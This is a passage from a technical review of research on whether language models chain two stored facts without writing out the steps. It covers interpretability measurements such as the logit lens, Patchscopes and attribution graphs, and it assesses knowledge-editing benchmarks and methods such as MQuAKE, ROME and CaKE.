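A direct link works only if it leads to one answer. If Russ has a spouse, a boss and a friend born in different cities, links from Russ to all three cities do not determine which one is the right answer. As the number of such relations rose from one to nine, accuracy fell in the simple model, in GPT-2 and in three newer designs. Lin and colleagues therefore describe the solution as a shortcut. Stronger regularisation (methods that keep weights small) recovered much of the lost accuracy and brought the vectors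 for "Russ's spouse" and "Hay" closer together, which suggests that the models were doing something closer to real chaining.

They found signs of the same shortcut in pretrained models fine-tuned on single real facts. When fine-tuning made a two-hop answer correct, the model also gave that answer more often to a prompt that left out the first relation, such as one asking for a novel's birthplace instead of its author's. They suggest that pretraining already provides an identity bridge because it teaches models to repeat text. But that can't be enough for chaining, since Llama 3 8B failed to chain the two invented facts even though it can presumably repeat "Hay", an ordinary token.

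### How much exposure a model needs

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, used natural language instead of symbols. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and trained GPT-2 models on them from scratch. For half of the people (the first group), the training text also contained two-hop statements, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." For the other half (the second group), it contained only single facts, and their friends and enemies all came from the second group too. They then fine-tuned each model on questions about three quarters of the first group and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the second group.

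Without two-hop statements, a model that recalled 97 percent of the single facts answered about 1 percent of the two-hop questions. The team tried nine ways of adding to the training text:

| Added text about the first group | First group, two-hop | Second group, two-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts again, as structured data | 1% | 1% |
| Two-hop sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Two-hop sentences that don't name the friend | 54% | 1% |
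| The same without the name, as structured data | 71% | 1% |
| Two-hop sentences and structured data, with and without the name | 76% | 1% |

No method helped the second group, and a Llama-style model showed the same pattern. Naming the friend did not help on its own, perhaps because the test questions leave the name out. Some of the added text also made the second group worse at recalling single facts. But this can't explain the failure, because these models got almost no two-hop questions right even when they could recall both facts.

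Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to two-hop contexts is necessary for implicit chaining. However, success in the first group is weak evidence of chaining, because the added text states two-hop facts about these people outright. A model could learn that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford as one more fact about Marcus. The team suspects that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a reusable skill. Three-hop accuracy stayed between 1 and 2 percent everywhere, which supports this.

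### Two hops when the prompt states the facts

Models can fail to chain two facts even when they don't need to recall either from their weights. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text. The models included transformers and linear models, a family that includes state-space models. The test prompt gives three people's birth years, then says that each of three more people was born in the same year as one of the first three. If Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model should complete "Bob was born in the year of" with 1987.

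Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 percent of the time. After training on 1 trillion tokens, every model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within five percentage points of that. Those transformers reached about 50 percent, but lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added to the prompt. When the prompt stated the year directly, all the models found it at least 99 percent of the time. Other wordings, other attributes and hybrid designs did not make two-hop answers reliable.

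Fine-tuning to follow instructions does not necessarily solve the problem. *Composition Collapse* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts that stated all the facts about invented entities. The model answered the sub-questions correctly in only 21.8 percent of cases, and in those cases it still got 88.9 percent of the main questions wrong. Those cases may be unusual, so the error rate may not apply to the rest of the test.

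By contrast, Llama 3 8B did better than chance on questions about Balesni and colleagues' couples when the prompt stated the facts. More training may be one reason, since Allen-Zhu puts the training budget of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B at about 15 times that of the models in the study. The two tests also differ in their questions and number of distractors, so the comparison is only suggestive.

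### Order, format or exposure

Layer order is one obstacle to chaining facts, but not the only one. If it were, Llama 3 8B should have chained about half of the invented facts, and Zhang and Chen's plain looped model should have had no trouble, yet both failed almost completely. Order still matters because the small models that succeeded either had a usable copy of the second fact in their upper layers or could run the same layers again.

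The evidence that representation format matters is more direct. Zhang and colleagues' models could use a second fact after one kind of first fact but not after another. Passing the bridge entity on as a token embedding also made looped models succeed where a plain loop had failed. Format alone is not enough either, since two Baton designs received the bridge entity as a token embedding and still lost much of their accuracy during further training.

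Exposure is a property of the training data, so it can work through both of the other causes. Training on two-hop examples can lead the model to store the second fact in the upper layers and to represent the bridge entity in a way that those layers can use. But Karmim and colleagues' claim that exposure is necessary holds only for the kind of training they tested. Baton models chained facts about entities that never appeared in a two-hop example, and Llama 3 8B chained new facts about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen with facts it had already learned about Scala. Lin and colleagues' models also succeeded without two-hop examples, although probably by a shortcut.

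None of these causes fully explains the two-hop curse in existing models. Fine-tuning may also store new facts in the weights in a form too narrow for other computations to use.

### What small models can tell us about frontier models

These experiments are good evidence of what a training method does or doesn't produce, because the researchers know exactly what the models saw. But their accuracy figures can't be carried over to frontier models, because Zhang and Chen's looped models have only about 3.4 million parameters, and most of the small models learned artificial facts with far less variety than ordinary text. Karmim and colleagues argue that more parameters can't make up for missing exposure. They found the same failure in models with 124 to 774 million parameters, but didn't test their added text on the larger ones.

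Allen-Zhu's models are closer to real ones but still small by frontier standards, and they were tested before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Only the largest transformers showed the first signs of two-hop ability, so the result is a poor basis for predicting that larger models will fail. Allen-Zhu expects they may well learn the skill. He recommends including simple reasoning examples early in pretraining, because a skill that the base model lacks may be hard to add later.

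Balesni and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments use the most realistic models, but the facts are unusual. Each bridge entity appeared in only a few facts, whereas a typical real entity appears in many documents and relations. In their tests of deployed models on real facts, the gap between direct answers and chain of thought seemed to shrink as models grew, although the models may have memorised some of the direct answers.

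## Measurements inside models answering two-step questions

Pretrained models have had far more varied training than the models in these experiments, and they answer some two-step questions about real people and places without writing out the steps. To see how, researchers read the vectors inside a model as it processes a prompt such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". If the model first identifies the singer and then his mother, the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, should be detectable in those vectors before the answer, Lula.

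### Two ways to read an intermediate vector

The simpler tool is the logit lens, which comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist. A transformer normally decodes only the vector that leaves its last layer. The logit lens applies the same decoder to a vector x from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(x))

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U holds one output vector for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Geva and colleagues used essentially this method to find Marvel and Ultron in the vector for "Iron Man". The method can work because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so vectors in the middle layers tend to have roughly the same format as those in the final layers.

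A vector may contain an entity that the logit lens doesn't show. In one of the post's examples, GPT-2 correctly repeated the word "plasma" from earlier in the text. The lens showed the word only in the very last layers, although the model must have carried the information in some form all along. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, such as BLOOM and GPT Neo.

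Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use the model itself as the decoder. They copy a vector from one prompt into a placeholder in a second prompt, which the model then continues. In the version that most multi-hop research uses, the second prompt briefly describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with the placeholder "x", so the model goes on to describe whatever the copied vector represents. With a similar prompt, the team decoded the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B. The model described a country for vectors from layers 1 to 3, a royal title for layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself for layer 6.

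Patchscopes can recover facts that linear methods miss. In GPT-J, it found a company's chief executive, one of the relations that linear maps capture worst, in 47.8 percent of cases, against 5.0 percent for a linear probe. The scoring was generous, since a case counted if the name appeared within 20 tokens for at least one choice of the layer that received the vector. The layers above the patch also keep computing, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that this can add information the vector didn't have. For example, a vector that represents only the song "Imagine" might lead the model to write that it is a song by John Lennon. A successful decoding therefore shows that the rest of the model can get from the vector to Lennon, but the model may not yet have taken that step when it produced the vector.

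### Evidence for each hop

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately in three LLaMA-2 models, using 45,595 questions of 52 types.

For the first hop, they applied the logit lens to the hidden vector at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". Then they changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist", and checked whether this probability fell. For the second hop, they shifted the same vector in the direction that most increases the probability of "Stevie Wonder" and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to its answer for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". A model that doesn't use the bridge entity should pass each test about half the time.

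| Test, at the best layer | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, different song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, different relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Yang and colleagues call the evidence substantial for the first hop and moderate for the second, and only the first improves with scale. The 7B model passed both tests in up to 46 percent of cases, which they compare with a chance level of 25 percent. But if the two test results were independent, the model would still pass both in about 0.71 × 0.64 = 45 percent of cases, so the average gives little sign that the two hops work together.

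The first-hop figure may also partly reflect ordinary next-word prediction. In the 7B model it peaked in the last layer, where no later layer could use the result, and "Stevie" is a plausible next word after "the singer of 'Superstition'".

The results behind these averages vary widely by type of question. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types passed both tests at least 64 percent of the time, which is the square of the 80 percent that the team required for a single hop. Questions about the national anthem of the country led by a given president passed between 66 and 82 percent of the time in every model. The team didn't limit the questions to facts that the models had learned. This avoids selecting only the easy cases, but some of the weak second-hop results may come from models that hadn't learned the second fact.

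### A second hop that starts too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layers where each hop takes place. They tested six Llama and Pythia models on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To remove shortcuts, they dropped a question if the model still answered it correctly with a key part missing, for example if it answered "Yoko Ono" when they left out either the song or the word "performer". They then compared the questions the model answered correctly with those it got wrong even though it could recall both facts separately.

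When the models answered correctly, Patchscopes found the intermediate answer (John Lennon) at the last token of its description ("Imagine") in 46 to 75 percent of cases. It found the final answer (Yoko Ono) at the last token of the question ("is") in 71 to 86 percent. In the five models with 32 to 40 layers, the intermediate answer first appeared between layers 5 and 9 on average, and the final answer between layers 13 and 17. In the 80-layer model, they first appeared at layers 27 and 31 on average. Attention knockout and two decoding methods also gave signs of information moving from the first position to the second, mostly in the middle layers.

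This order raises the same layer-order problem as in the theoretical work. If the second lookup starts only halfway through the layers, the remaining layers may not hold the fact it needs. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They ran a prompt, copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue from there. The vector then passes through some of the layers again, much as in a looped model.

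For 32 to 66 percent of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position, patching produced the right answer with at least one choice of layers. Patching the final token in LLaMA 2 13B worked best from upper layers into lower ones, as one would expect if the lower layers hold facts that the upper layers lack.

The repair rate is an upper limit on what any fixed choice of layers could achieve, because the team counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some repairs may be luck. For this reason, the team doesn't present back-patching as a practical method.

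In four of the six models, the first hop finished later on failed questions than on correctly answered ones, most clearly in LLaMA 3 8B (layer 11.9 instead of 8.9). In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it finished slightly earlier. Resolving the bridge entity late probably explains some failures, but many must have another cause.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, challenge the idea that models resolve the hops in order. They used the same Patchscopes prompt on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, with questions of up to four hops from the MQuAKE benchmark. For questions that a model answered correctly, they recorded the earliest layer at which each entity became decodable. If the hops run in order, the first bridge entity should become decodable at the subject at an earlier layer than the final answer does at the last token. In layer-order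 inversion, the final answer becomes decodable at the earlier layer.

| Hops (Llama 3 8B) | First bridge entity at the subject, average layer | Final answer at the last token, average layer | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

(The last column covers only questions where both entities were decodable.)

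For two hops, the averages agree with the earlier finding. The answer comes first on average only for four hops, by 1.4 layers, and even this gap may be partly noise. Vectors from the first few layers often produce random text in Patchscopes, where common names such as countries can match an answer by chance, and a single chance match is enough to set the "earliest layer". To reduce this noise, Liu and colleagues discarded the 90 percent of outputs least similar to the question. The gap shrank to 0.2 layers with one version of this filter and 0.8 with another. In GPT-J, on average, the answer never came before the first bridge entity for any number of hops.

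At the last token, the entities appeared in the reverse order of the chain. For four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer appeared at layer 4.2 on average, followed by the third bridge entity at 6.1, the second at 13.2 and the first at 19.4. GPT-J showed the same order. However, a model that resolves the bridge entities at the subject's position may not need them at the last token.

To explain their results, Liu and colleagues propose a version of the three-stage account in which the early layers recall related entities at later tokens as well as at the subject, before attention extracts the answer. An entity from late in the chain can become available before the model has resolved the steps that lead to it, because the context makes that entity likely. On this account, when a model has stored every fact but fails the whole question, either the early layers have recalled too little or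 attention has extracted the wrong thing. The later entities were harder to decode in such failures.

They also tested whether the early signal affects the answer. They ran each prompt with noise added to the subject, copied single vectors from that run into a normal one, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. In GPT-J, early vectors at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the subject, and the difference grew with more hops. In Llama 3 8B, they mattered much less. Yet the early answers appear mainly in Llama 3 8B, where the early signal has little effect. GPT-J depends on that signal, but on average it doesn't show the answer before the first bridge entity. The argument that models use the answers they recall early is therefore incomplete.

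### Whether both accounts can hold

The two accounts are compatible if neither claims to cover every question. Biran and colleagues found that the bridge entity usually comes before the answer in two-hop questions, but it didn't in 37 percent of the cases that Liu and colleagues could compare. A model may use both a step-by-step route and a direct one on the same question. Biran and colleagues expected other routes to exist, and in three of their six models the answer became decodable at the last token slightly before the bridge entity did, which may be a sign of one.

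Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of questions. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, from the song alone. Liu and colleagues required only that the model get the full question and each single fact right, so some of their inversions may be such shortcuts.

Back-patching should work under both accounts, so it can't distinguish between them. On the step-by-step account, it gives the second hop access to facts in the lower layers. Liu and colleagues argue instead that it adds the missing early recall.

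The measurements also don't cleanly test whether answers are precomputed, meaning that the subject's vector already contains the answers to possible two-hop questions. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to two-hop questions could be decoded at the subject from layer 5.2 on average, almost as early as the bridge entity. This could reflect precomputation or the order of words in the question. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", both relations come before the subject, so the vector at "Imagine" can contain information from the whole question, and the model could have computed the answer there for this question alone. A better test would name the song first and try to decode the answer from its vector before the model processes either relation.

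### Changing Texas to California

Decoding can't show whether a model uses what its vectors contain. The best-known test of whether it does is a case study in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The study examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

They trained a replacement model, which imitates the MLP layers with 30 million features. A feature is a unit that is active only on certain inputs and often has a recognisable meaning, such as Texas. They then used the replacement model to compute an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature contributes to others and to the output. The graph takes the attention weights as given and doesn't explain them. After the team grouped related features by hand, the graph showed "Dallas" features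 activating "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the team checked it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

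The swap is stronger evidence than a decoded bridge entity. The prompt still said Dallas, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain the new answer. The model must have looked up the capital of whichever state the features represented. A swap alone could activate a route the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov and colleagues showed for single facts, but the suppression tests make that less likely here. Some swaps to places that aren't US states worked only with a larger change, which suggests this second lookup is partly specialised for states.

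The case shows that a two-hop answer can pass through an intermediate step that researchers can read and change. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Lindsey and colleagues chose examples where their method worked. They report that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Repairs at the attention layers

If a model has stored both facts but can't combine them, supplying the bridge entity at the right place might correct the answer. *Memory Injections* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) tested this in two GPT-2 models. One prompt called for the country with the world's largest coral reef. The team used the model's decoder matrix to convert "The Great Barrier Reef" into a vector, multiplied it by a chosen strength, and added it to the output of one attention layer.

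Injection at the best layer and strength raised the average probability of the right answer by 45 percent in GPT-2 Small and 68 percent in GPT-2 Large on 106 handwritten prompts. Injecting random words usually lowered it. On 1,000 automatically generated prompts the gains were 424 and 204 percent, but they are weak evidence about chaining because GPT-2 Small could barely recall the facts it had to combine. Without injection, it gave the right answers to these prompts an average probability of only 0.09 percent, and 0.07 percent even when the prompt named the bridge entity.

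Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that attention heads fail to retrieve the bridge entity. The injection alone can't establish this. A layer's attention output is added to the residual stream, so adding a vector to that output has the same effect as adding it to the stream directly, whichever component failed to supply it.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, directly compared attention and MLP layers. They started from questions that LLaMA-2 7B and the smaller OpenAlpaca 3B got wrong even though the models could recall both facts. Some wrong answers stopped after the first hop, such as answering "France" when the question asked for a country's head of state. Others looked like failed shortcuts. When asked for the home country of the sport associated with the footballer Giorgio Chinaglia, the model answered "Italy", where Chinaglia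 came from, instead of "England".

With the logit lens, the team found that the bridge entity usually peaked at the last token in an earlier layer than the answer did. Removing the bridge entity from the vector in layers 15 to 20 made the right answer less likely, while removing random words had almost no effect. This supports the view that the model uses the bridge entity, but random words are a weak control because a vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens. Removing one word therefore also changes the scores of others, probably including related ones such as the answer.

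To find where the process fails, Li and colleagues ran the model on each failed question and on the single-hop question that names the bridge entity. They then copied the output of one component at a time from the single-hop run into the failed run. Copying the attention output at the last token in layers 18 and 19 helped most.

They then made the repair permanent with an editing method called CREME. It uses ROME's formula, but on the output matrix of an attention layer instead of an MLP layer. The key k* is what the matrix receives in the failed two-hop run, and the value v* is what it produces in the successful single-hop run. The edited layer therefore responds to "the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia" much as it would to "association football". Unlike ROME, CREME doesn't need to be given the right answer. The team compared the two methods on OpenAlpaca 3B:

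| Effect of the edit | CREME | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer beats the old wrong one | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| The same for a paraphrased question | 70.5% | 62.5% |
| Change in the probability of the right answer to other questions with the same first hop | +361% | +124% |
| Change in the probability of the edited answer on unrelated questions (lower is better) | +124% | +537% |

Before the edit, the first two figures were 58.0 and 42.7 percent. The third row matters most because it suggests that CREME repairs the first hop in a way that other second hops can use. The methods differ in what they insert as well as where, so the comparison doesn't prove that attention is the better place to edit. But edits also worked best in roughly the layers that the search had identified, unlike the single-fact edits that Hase and colleagues studied. For the localised account, this means a model can store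 both facts and still fail because information about the bridge entity doesn't reach the last token in a usable form.

Li and colleagues also repeated the memory injections on LLaMA-2 7B. The injections raised the probability of the right answer by 221 percent on the target questions, but they raised the probability of that same answer by 2,672 percent on unrelated questions, where it started very low. Much of the effect may therefore be simple association, with "The Great Barrier Reef" making "Australia" more likely whatever the question is.

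### How the choice of questions affects the results

These studies select questions differently, which affects how much two-hop reasoning they find. Yang and colleagues kept questions regardless of which facts the model could recall, and found moderate evidence for the second hop. Biran and colleagues kept only questions where the model could recall the first fact and answered the full question correctly, or could recall both facts but answered it incorrectly. They found a much clearer sequence, partly because their correct group consists of cases where some route to the answer worked. Their filter also removes only shortcuts that produce the right answer on their own. A weaker link from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono could still help when the model processes the full question.

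Studies that try to repair these errors test an even narrower selection of questions. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used a Patchscope to fix two-hop errors in Vicuna 13B. They processed a phrase such as "the company that created Visual Basic Script" separately and copied its final vector to the end of "The current CEO of". Accuracy rose from 19.57 to 50 percent, compared with 35.71 percent when they asked the model to think step by step. But they tested only the 46 of 1,104 questions for which the model could recall both facts, so the gain is 14 questions. They also counted a question as correct if any pair of layers worked, and they chose where to copy the vector using their knowledge of how each question was built.

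## Editing experiments: whether a changed fact reaches its consequences

In editing experiments, researchers change a fact the model has learned and then ask it questions that depend on that fact. These experiments are the most direct test of the third claim in the localised linear account. If changing the association stored in a few layers makes the model behave as if the new fact were true, its answers to those questions should change too.

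### MQuAKE and RippleEdits

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata and kept those in which GPT-J could recall every fact. They edited one or more facts in each chain and asked a question that depends on all of them. In one example, the question is which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters in. The true chain runs from Andrew Stanton through Pixar to Emeryville. One edit makes James Watt the creator, and another moves Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the right answer becomes Beijing. Each question has three wordings, and the model passes if it gets any of them right.

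The edits took hold, but the multi-hop answers mostly did not follow:

| GPT-J | New facts recalled | Multi-hop questions, direct | Multi-hop questions, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

On a second dataset of real changes, such as a new British prime minister, both methods inserted every new fact, but direct multi-hop accuracy fell from 34.3 to 0.3 percent. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the methods were "hard coding" facts into the weights instead of integrating them.

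The comparison with the unedited model exaggerates the damage, because a memorised link between WALL-E and Emeryville could help the model answer before the edit but favours the wrong answer afterwards. The chain-of-thought results are harder to dismiss, because a model that writes out its steps does not need latent reasoning. Even then, ROME reached only half the accuracy of the unedited model, which suggests that an edit can change the answer to a direct question without taking effect in a longer chain of reasoning.

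These results are now mainly of historical interest. In September 2024, the team corrected conflicting facts in the 3,000-question subset that most later work uses. Later papers use different versions, models and prompts, so their scores can be compared only within a paper.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested a wider range of consequences. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 5,000 edits and six kinds of test. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

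- Logical generalisation: Prince should now also be Carminowe's sibling.
- Compositionality I: the professions of Prince's siblings should include Carminowe's.
- Compositionality II: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should include Carminowe.
- Subject aliasing: the edit should also hold for "Prince Roger Nelson".
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling.
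- Relation specificity: Prince's mother should stay the same.

Three editing methods, tested on five models, were good at changing the target fact but did poorly on most of these tests. Larger models did better, and edits to well-known entities caused more logical errors. *ChainEdit* (2025), which proposes a method for this problem, calls logical generalisation the hardest category.

In both studies, the methods that worked best did not change the model's weights. Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt. Zhong and colleagues built MeLLo, which stores the edits as a list of sentences, has the model split each question into sub-questions, and checks each tentative answer against the list. With GPT-J, MeLLo correctly answered 38.9 percent of the MQuAKE questions, but this fell to 14.2 percent when the list held the edits for 3,000 questions at once. Both methods supply the new fact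 as text, so the model does not have to retrieve it from its weights.

### When the new object is the answer, and when it is the bridge

The two compositionality tests differ in what the model must do with the edited fact. The answer to the Paisley Park question is the new object itself, Carminowe. To answer the question about professions, the model has to use Carminowe as a bridge entity and look up another fact about him. This report calls questions of the second type bridge questions.

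MQuAKE mixes the two types. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) separated them and found that the answer was the newly written object in 241 of 300 two-hop test cases for Qwen2.5 7B. A method that failed every bridge question could still score 80 percent. Across three models, plain fine-tuning on the new fact and six paraphrases answered 81 to 89 percent of the questions that end in the new object, but only about 30 percent of the bridge questions. The combined score for Qwen2.5 7B, 71 percent, greatly overstates how well the model reasons with the new fact.

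Fine-tuning trains the model to output the new object, so the model may need little chaining to answer a question that asks for this object. A model that had learned to answer "Japan" to almost any question about a person's country would also do well on such questions. The fine-tuned models did overgeneralise in this way to some extent. Qwen2.5 7B still recalled only 42 percent of the facts it had recalled before fine-tuning about other subjects with the same relation.

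For locate-then-edit methods, the mixture hides the opposite pattern. They do badly when the new object is the answer and much better when it is the bridge. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, found this for PMET, a refinement of MEMIT. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, found it for ROME, and Shi for AlphaEdit:

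| Two-hop accuracy after one edit | First fact edited (new object is the bridge) | Second fact edited (new object is the answer) |
|---|---|---|
| PMET, GPT-J | 64% | 3% |
| ROME at layer 5, GPT-J | 28% | 4% |
| AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5 7B | 58% | 9% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 30% | 6% |
| AlphaEdit, Qwen3 8B | 39% | 12% |

The ROME formula predicts the results in the last column, since an edit takes effect only when the prompt produces something close to the subject's key. If the edit makes Hartford the capital of Spain, a question that names Spain produces that key. But a question about "the capital city of the country where Barcelona is located" requires the model to work out Spain internally, and by then the computation has usually passed the edited layer or moved to another token.

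The other column supports the localised account more than the headline results do. On a larger set of 213 bridge questions, models edited with AlphaEdit scored 46 to 53 percent, while the unedited models scored 51 to 54 percent on the same chains with their original facts. A local edit to the early MLP layers can therefore produce a fact that works almost as well as an original one, if the edited fact comes first in the chain and the question names its subject.

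### Writing the fact into more layers

If the second lookup takes place in later layers, the obvious remedy is to edit those layers too. Zhang, Li and colleagues first checked where it happens in GPT-J. Using the logit lens, they found that, at the last token, the signal for the bridge entity peaked in layers 15 to 17 and the signal for the answer in layers 21 to 24. Removing the bridge entity from the outputs of MLP layers 17 to 21 weakened the signal for the answer in those outputs, while removing a random word had almost no effect. They concluded that a model recalls the same fact from shallow MLP layers when the question names the subject and from deeper ones when it doesn't.

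Their method, IFMET, therefore edits each fact twice, first in the shallow layers using an ordinary prompt, such as "The capital city of Spain is", and then in deeper layers using a two-hop prompt, such as the one about Barcelona. With chain-of-thought prompts, accuracy on MQuAKE rose from 17.0 percent with PMET to 31.0 percent with IFMET. With direct answers, it rose from 11.2 to 23.0 percent, and most of the gain came from questions where the edited fact is the last hop (6.5 to 33.4 percent).

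The gain required both editing the deeper layers and using the two-hop prompts. On a smaller test set, PMET scored 15.9 percent and IFMET 28.4. Editing the deeper layers with the ordinary prompt gave 17.7 percent, and editing the shallow layers with the two-hop prompt gave 15.1. This is good evidence that the two kinds of recall differ. But IFMET still trains the model to produce the new object as an answer, to both ordinary and two-hop prompts. The two-hop prompts also use MQuAKE's own facts, so some may resemble the test questions.

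He and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, which they call redundant editing. They computed a separate ROME edit for each of several GPT-J layers between 5 and 20, then put all the edited layers into the same model. Extra copies of a fact should let the model complete more chains, as in the toy model of layer order. Average accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 16.1 percent with one edited layer to 31.6 percent with six.

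All of the improvement came from questions where the edited fact is the second hop:

| ROME in GPT-J | First fact edited | Second fact edited | Facts about similar subjects preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| Layer 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| Layers 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

The last column makes it doubtful that the six-layer edit repairs chaining. For 83 percent of the similar subjects tested, the model rated the new object above the right answer. A model that gives the new object in response to almost any related question will get many second-hop questions right, because the new object is the correct answer to those questions. He and colleagues list this overfitting among ROME's failures. Their models also became worse at the unedited first hop (from 74.9 to 50.1 percent) and produced much more repetitive text.

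Editing only a late layer did little, and for a different reason. After an edit at layer 20, GPT-J correctly answered a rephrased direct question about the new fact only 28 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent after an edit at layer 5. He and colleagues suggest that the subject's key in later layers depends more on the wording of the prompt, so the lookup may miss the new fact even when it is stored in a layer that comes at the right point in the order.

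Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, choose which layers to edit by scoring individual MLP neurons. They score two types: "value" neurons, which directly raise the probability of the answer, and "query" neurons, which activate value neurons in later layers. In GPT-J, removing the 100 most important query neurons from a single layer lowered multi-hop performance by 46 or 62 percent, depending on the layer. ACE edits the layers with the highest scores for both types.

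ACE reached 46.5 percent on a filtered set of MQuAKE questions in GPT-J and 58.2 percent in Qwen3 8B. The paper reports gains of 9.4 and 37.5 percentage points over PMET, but the best alternatives were MEMIT in GPT-J, at 38.6 percent, and ROME in Qwen3 8B, at 28.8 percent. The gains over those are about 8 and 29 points. On questions with a single edited fact, MEMIT beat ACE in GPT-J by 64 to 45 percent. The locations also need checking, because the paper places GPT-J's value neurons in layers 28 to 30, and the model has only 28 layers. The results do support the claim that fixed editing layers transfer badly between models, since the older methods did much worse on Qwen3 8B.

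### Practice questions and circuits

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, give a similar explanation for why edits to early layers fail, and extend it to methods such as WISE, which edit late layers. If a late-layer edit changes the first-hop fact, the model has already looked up the old fact in earlier layers. WISE accordingly did worse on first hops than on second hops, while ROME did worse on second hops.

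Yao and colleagues also studied unedited models that could recall both facts but failed to combine them. In some cases, Llama 3 8B failed every question that required a given bridge entity. Patchscopes then found the entity at the last token only 18 percent of the time, and on average not until layer 21 of 32. In other cases, the model could use the bridge entity in some questions but not in the one being tested. The entity was then present 60 percent of the time, but the answer only 23 percent. They conclude that the bridge entity sometimes fails to arrive and sometimes arrives as too weak a signal to start the second lookup.

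Their remedy, CaKE, trains the model on questions that require the new fact, without choosing which layers to edit. Another language model writes these questions for each edit. Suppose the edit makes a person a citizen of Japan. In one question, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must name the page that shows this person's country. In another, three people are described by the colour of their clothes, and the model must give the citizenship of the one in green. The training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix.

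Llama 3 8B answered 57.3 percent of the MQuAKE questions correctly after editing with CaKE, compared with 27.6 percent for LoRA without the practice questions, 23.2 percent for the team's own version of IFMET and 17.6 percent for ROME. Qwen2.5 7B scored 61.4 percent with CaKE and 25.7 percent with IFMET. The benefit was smaller in Llama 3 70B, which scored 65.4 percent with CaKE and 53.2 percent with LoRA alone.

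Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, restrict the training to a circuit. Their method, MCircKE, compares a multi-hop prompt, such as one about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country, with the same prompt about Lionel Messi. It gives each connection e between two components of the model a score:

score(e) = (x_clean − x_corrupt) × average of ∂L/∂x_e

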